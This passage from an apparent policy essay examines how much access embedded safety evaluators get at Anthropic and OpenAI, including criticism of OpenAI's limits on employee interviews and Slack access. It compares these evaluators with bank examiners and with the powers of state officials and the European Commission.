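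The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, since they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. The acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's work, and Apollo's project will take about two person-years. That is enough time to answer a few well-chosen questions but not to establish that nothing else is wrong, and the reports should not suggest otherwise. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more positive and hoped that Anthropic's arrangement would become standard.

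Most of the criticism in November concerned OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

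OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators of unreleased models to ideally have about the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had since dismissed Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety, and all three said they were worried about the commitment to embedded evaluators.

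OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Boise State Public Radio reports that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to formally confirm what they learn informally. OpenAI also links the programme to the voluntary White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, which requires much less than Altman promised.

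OpenAI's terms are not "employee-like access" in the plain sense of the words, because an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking for a list. Some limits are sensible, since many evaluators also work with rival companies and could carry secrets between them. But the limits may also hide failures like the one before the Hugging Face attack, when different teams at OpenAI did not connect the warnings they had seen. An evaluator might discover such a failure by reading the teams' messages, but is unlikely to find it in a selected set of training records.

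Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, and also say clearly that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Apollo's freedom to publish unfavourable conclusions, and to explain how redactions affect them, improves on the terms of the summer pilot.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. In both settings, resident examiners learn how the institution operates, read documents that outsiders could not know to request, and notice changes from year to year.

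METR's team lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. In the United States, federal law entitles national bank examiners to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's team has only the rights in its agreement with Anthropic. If it found that a training run was dangerous, it could warn the managers and later the public, but only Anthropic could stop the run.

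Krell used the comparison with bank supervision to criticize Anthropic on scale. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate, which reduces the risk that they become too friendly with the people they supervise. A small group of evaluators with rare skills would find it hard to rotate in the same way.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports US law keeps confidential, METR can publish its conclusions. This lets investors, customers and legislators react, which partly makes up for METR's lack of power. Publication helps less when the company has redacted the evidence those readers would need to judge how serious the problem is.

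Legal powers do not guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Governments that want real examiners for AI would need people willing to use their powers and a rule specifying which findings require them to act.

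For now, state officials have more power over AI companies than embedded evaluators. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages like those OpenAI withholds from its assessors, though usually long after the events.

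The European Commission is the nearest equivalent to a bank examiner, because the AI Act gives it legal powers to inspect models, though it had not yet used those powers to evaluate one.
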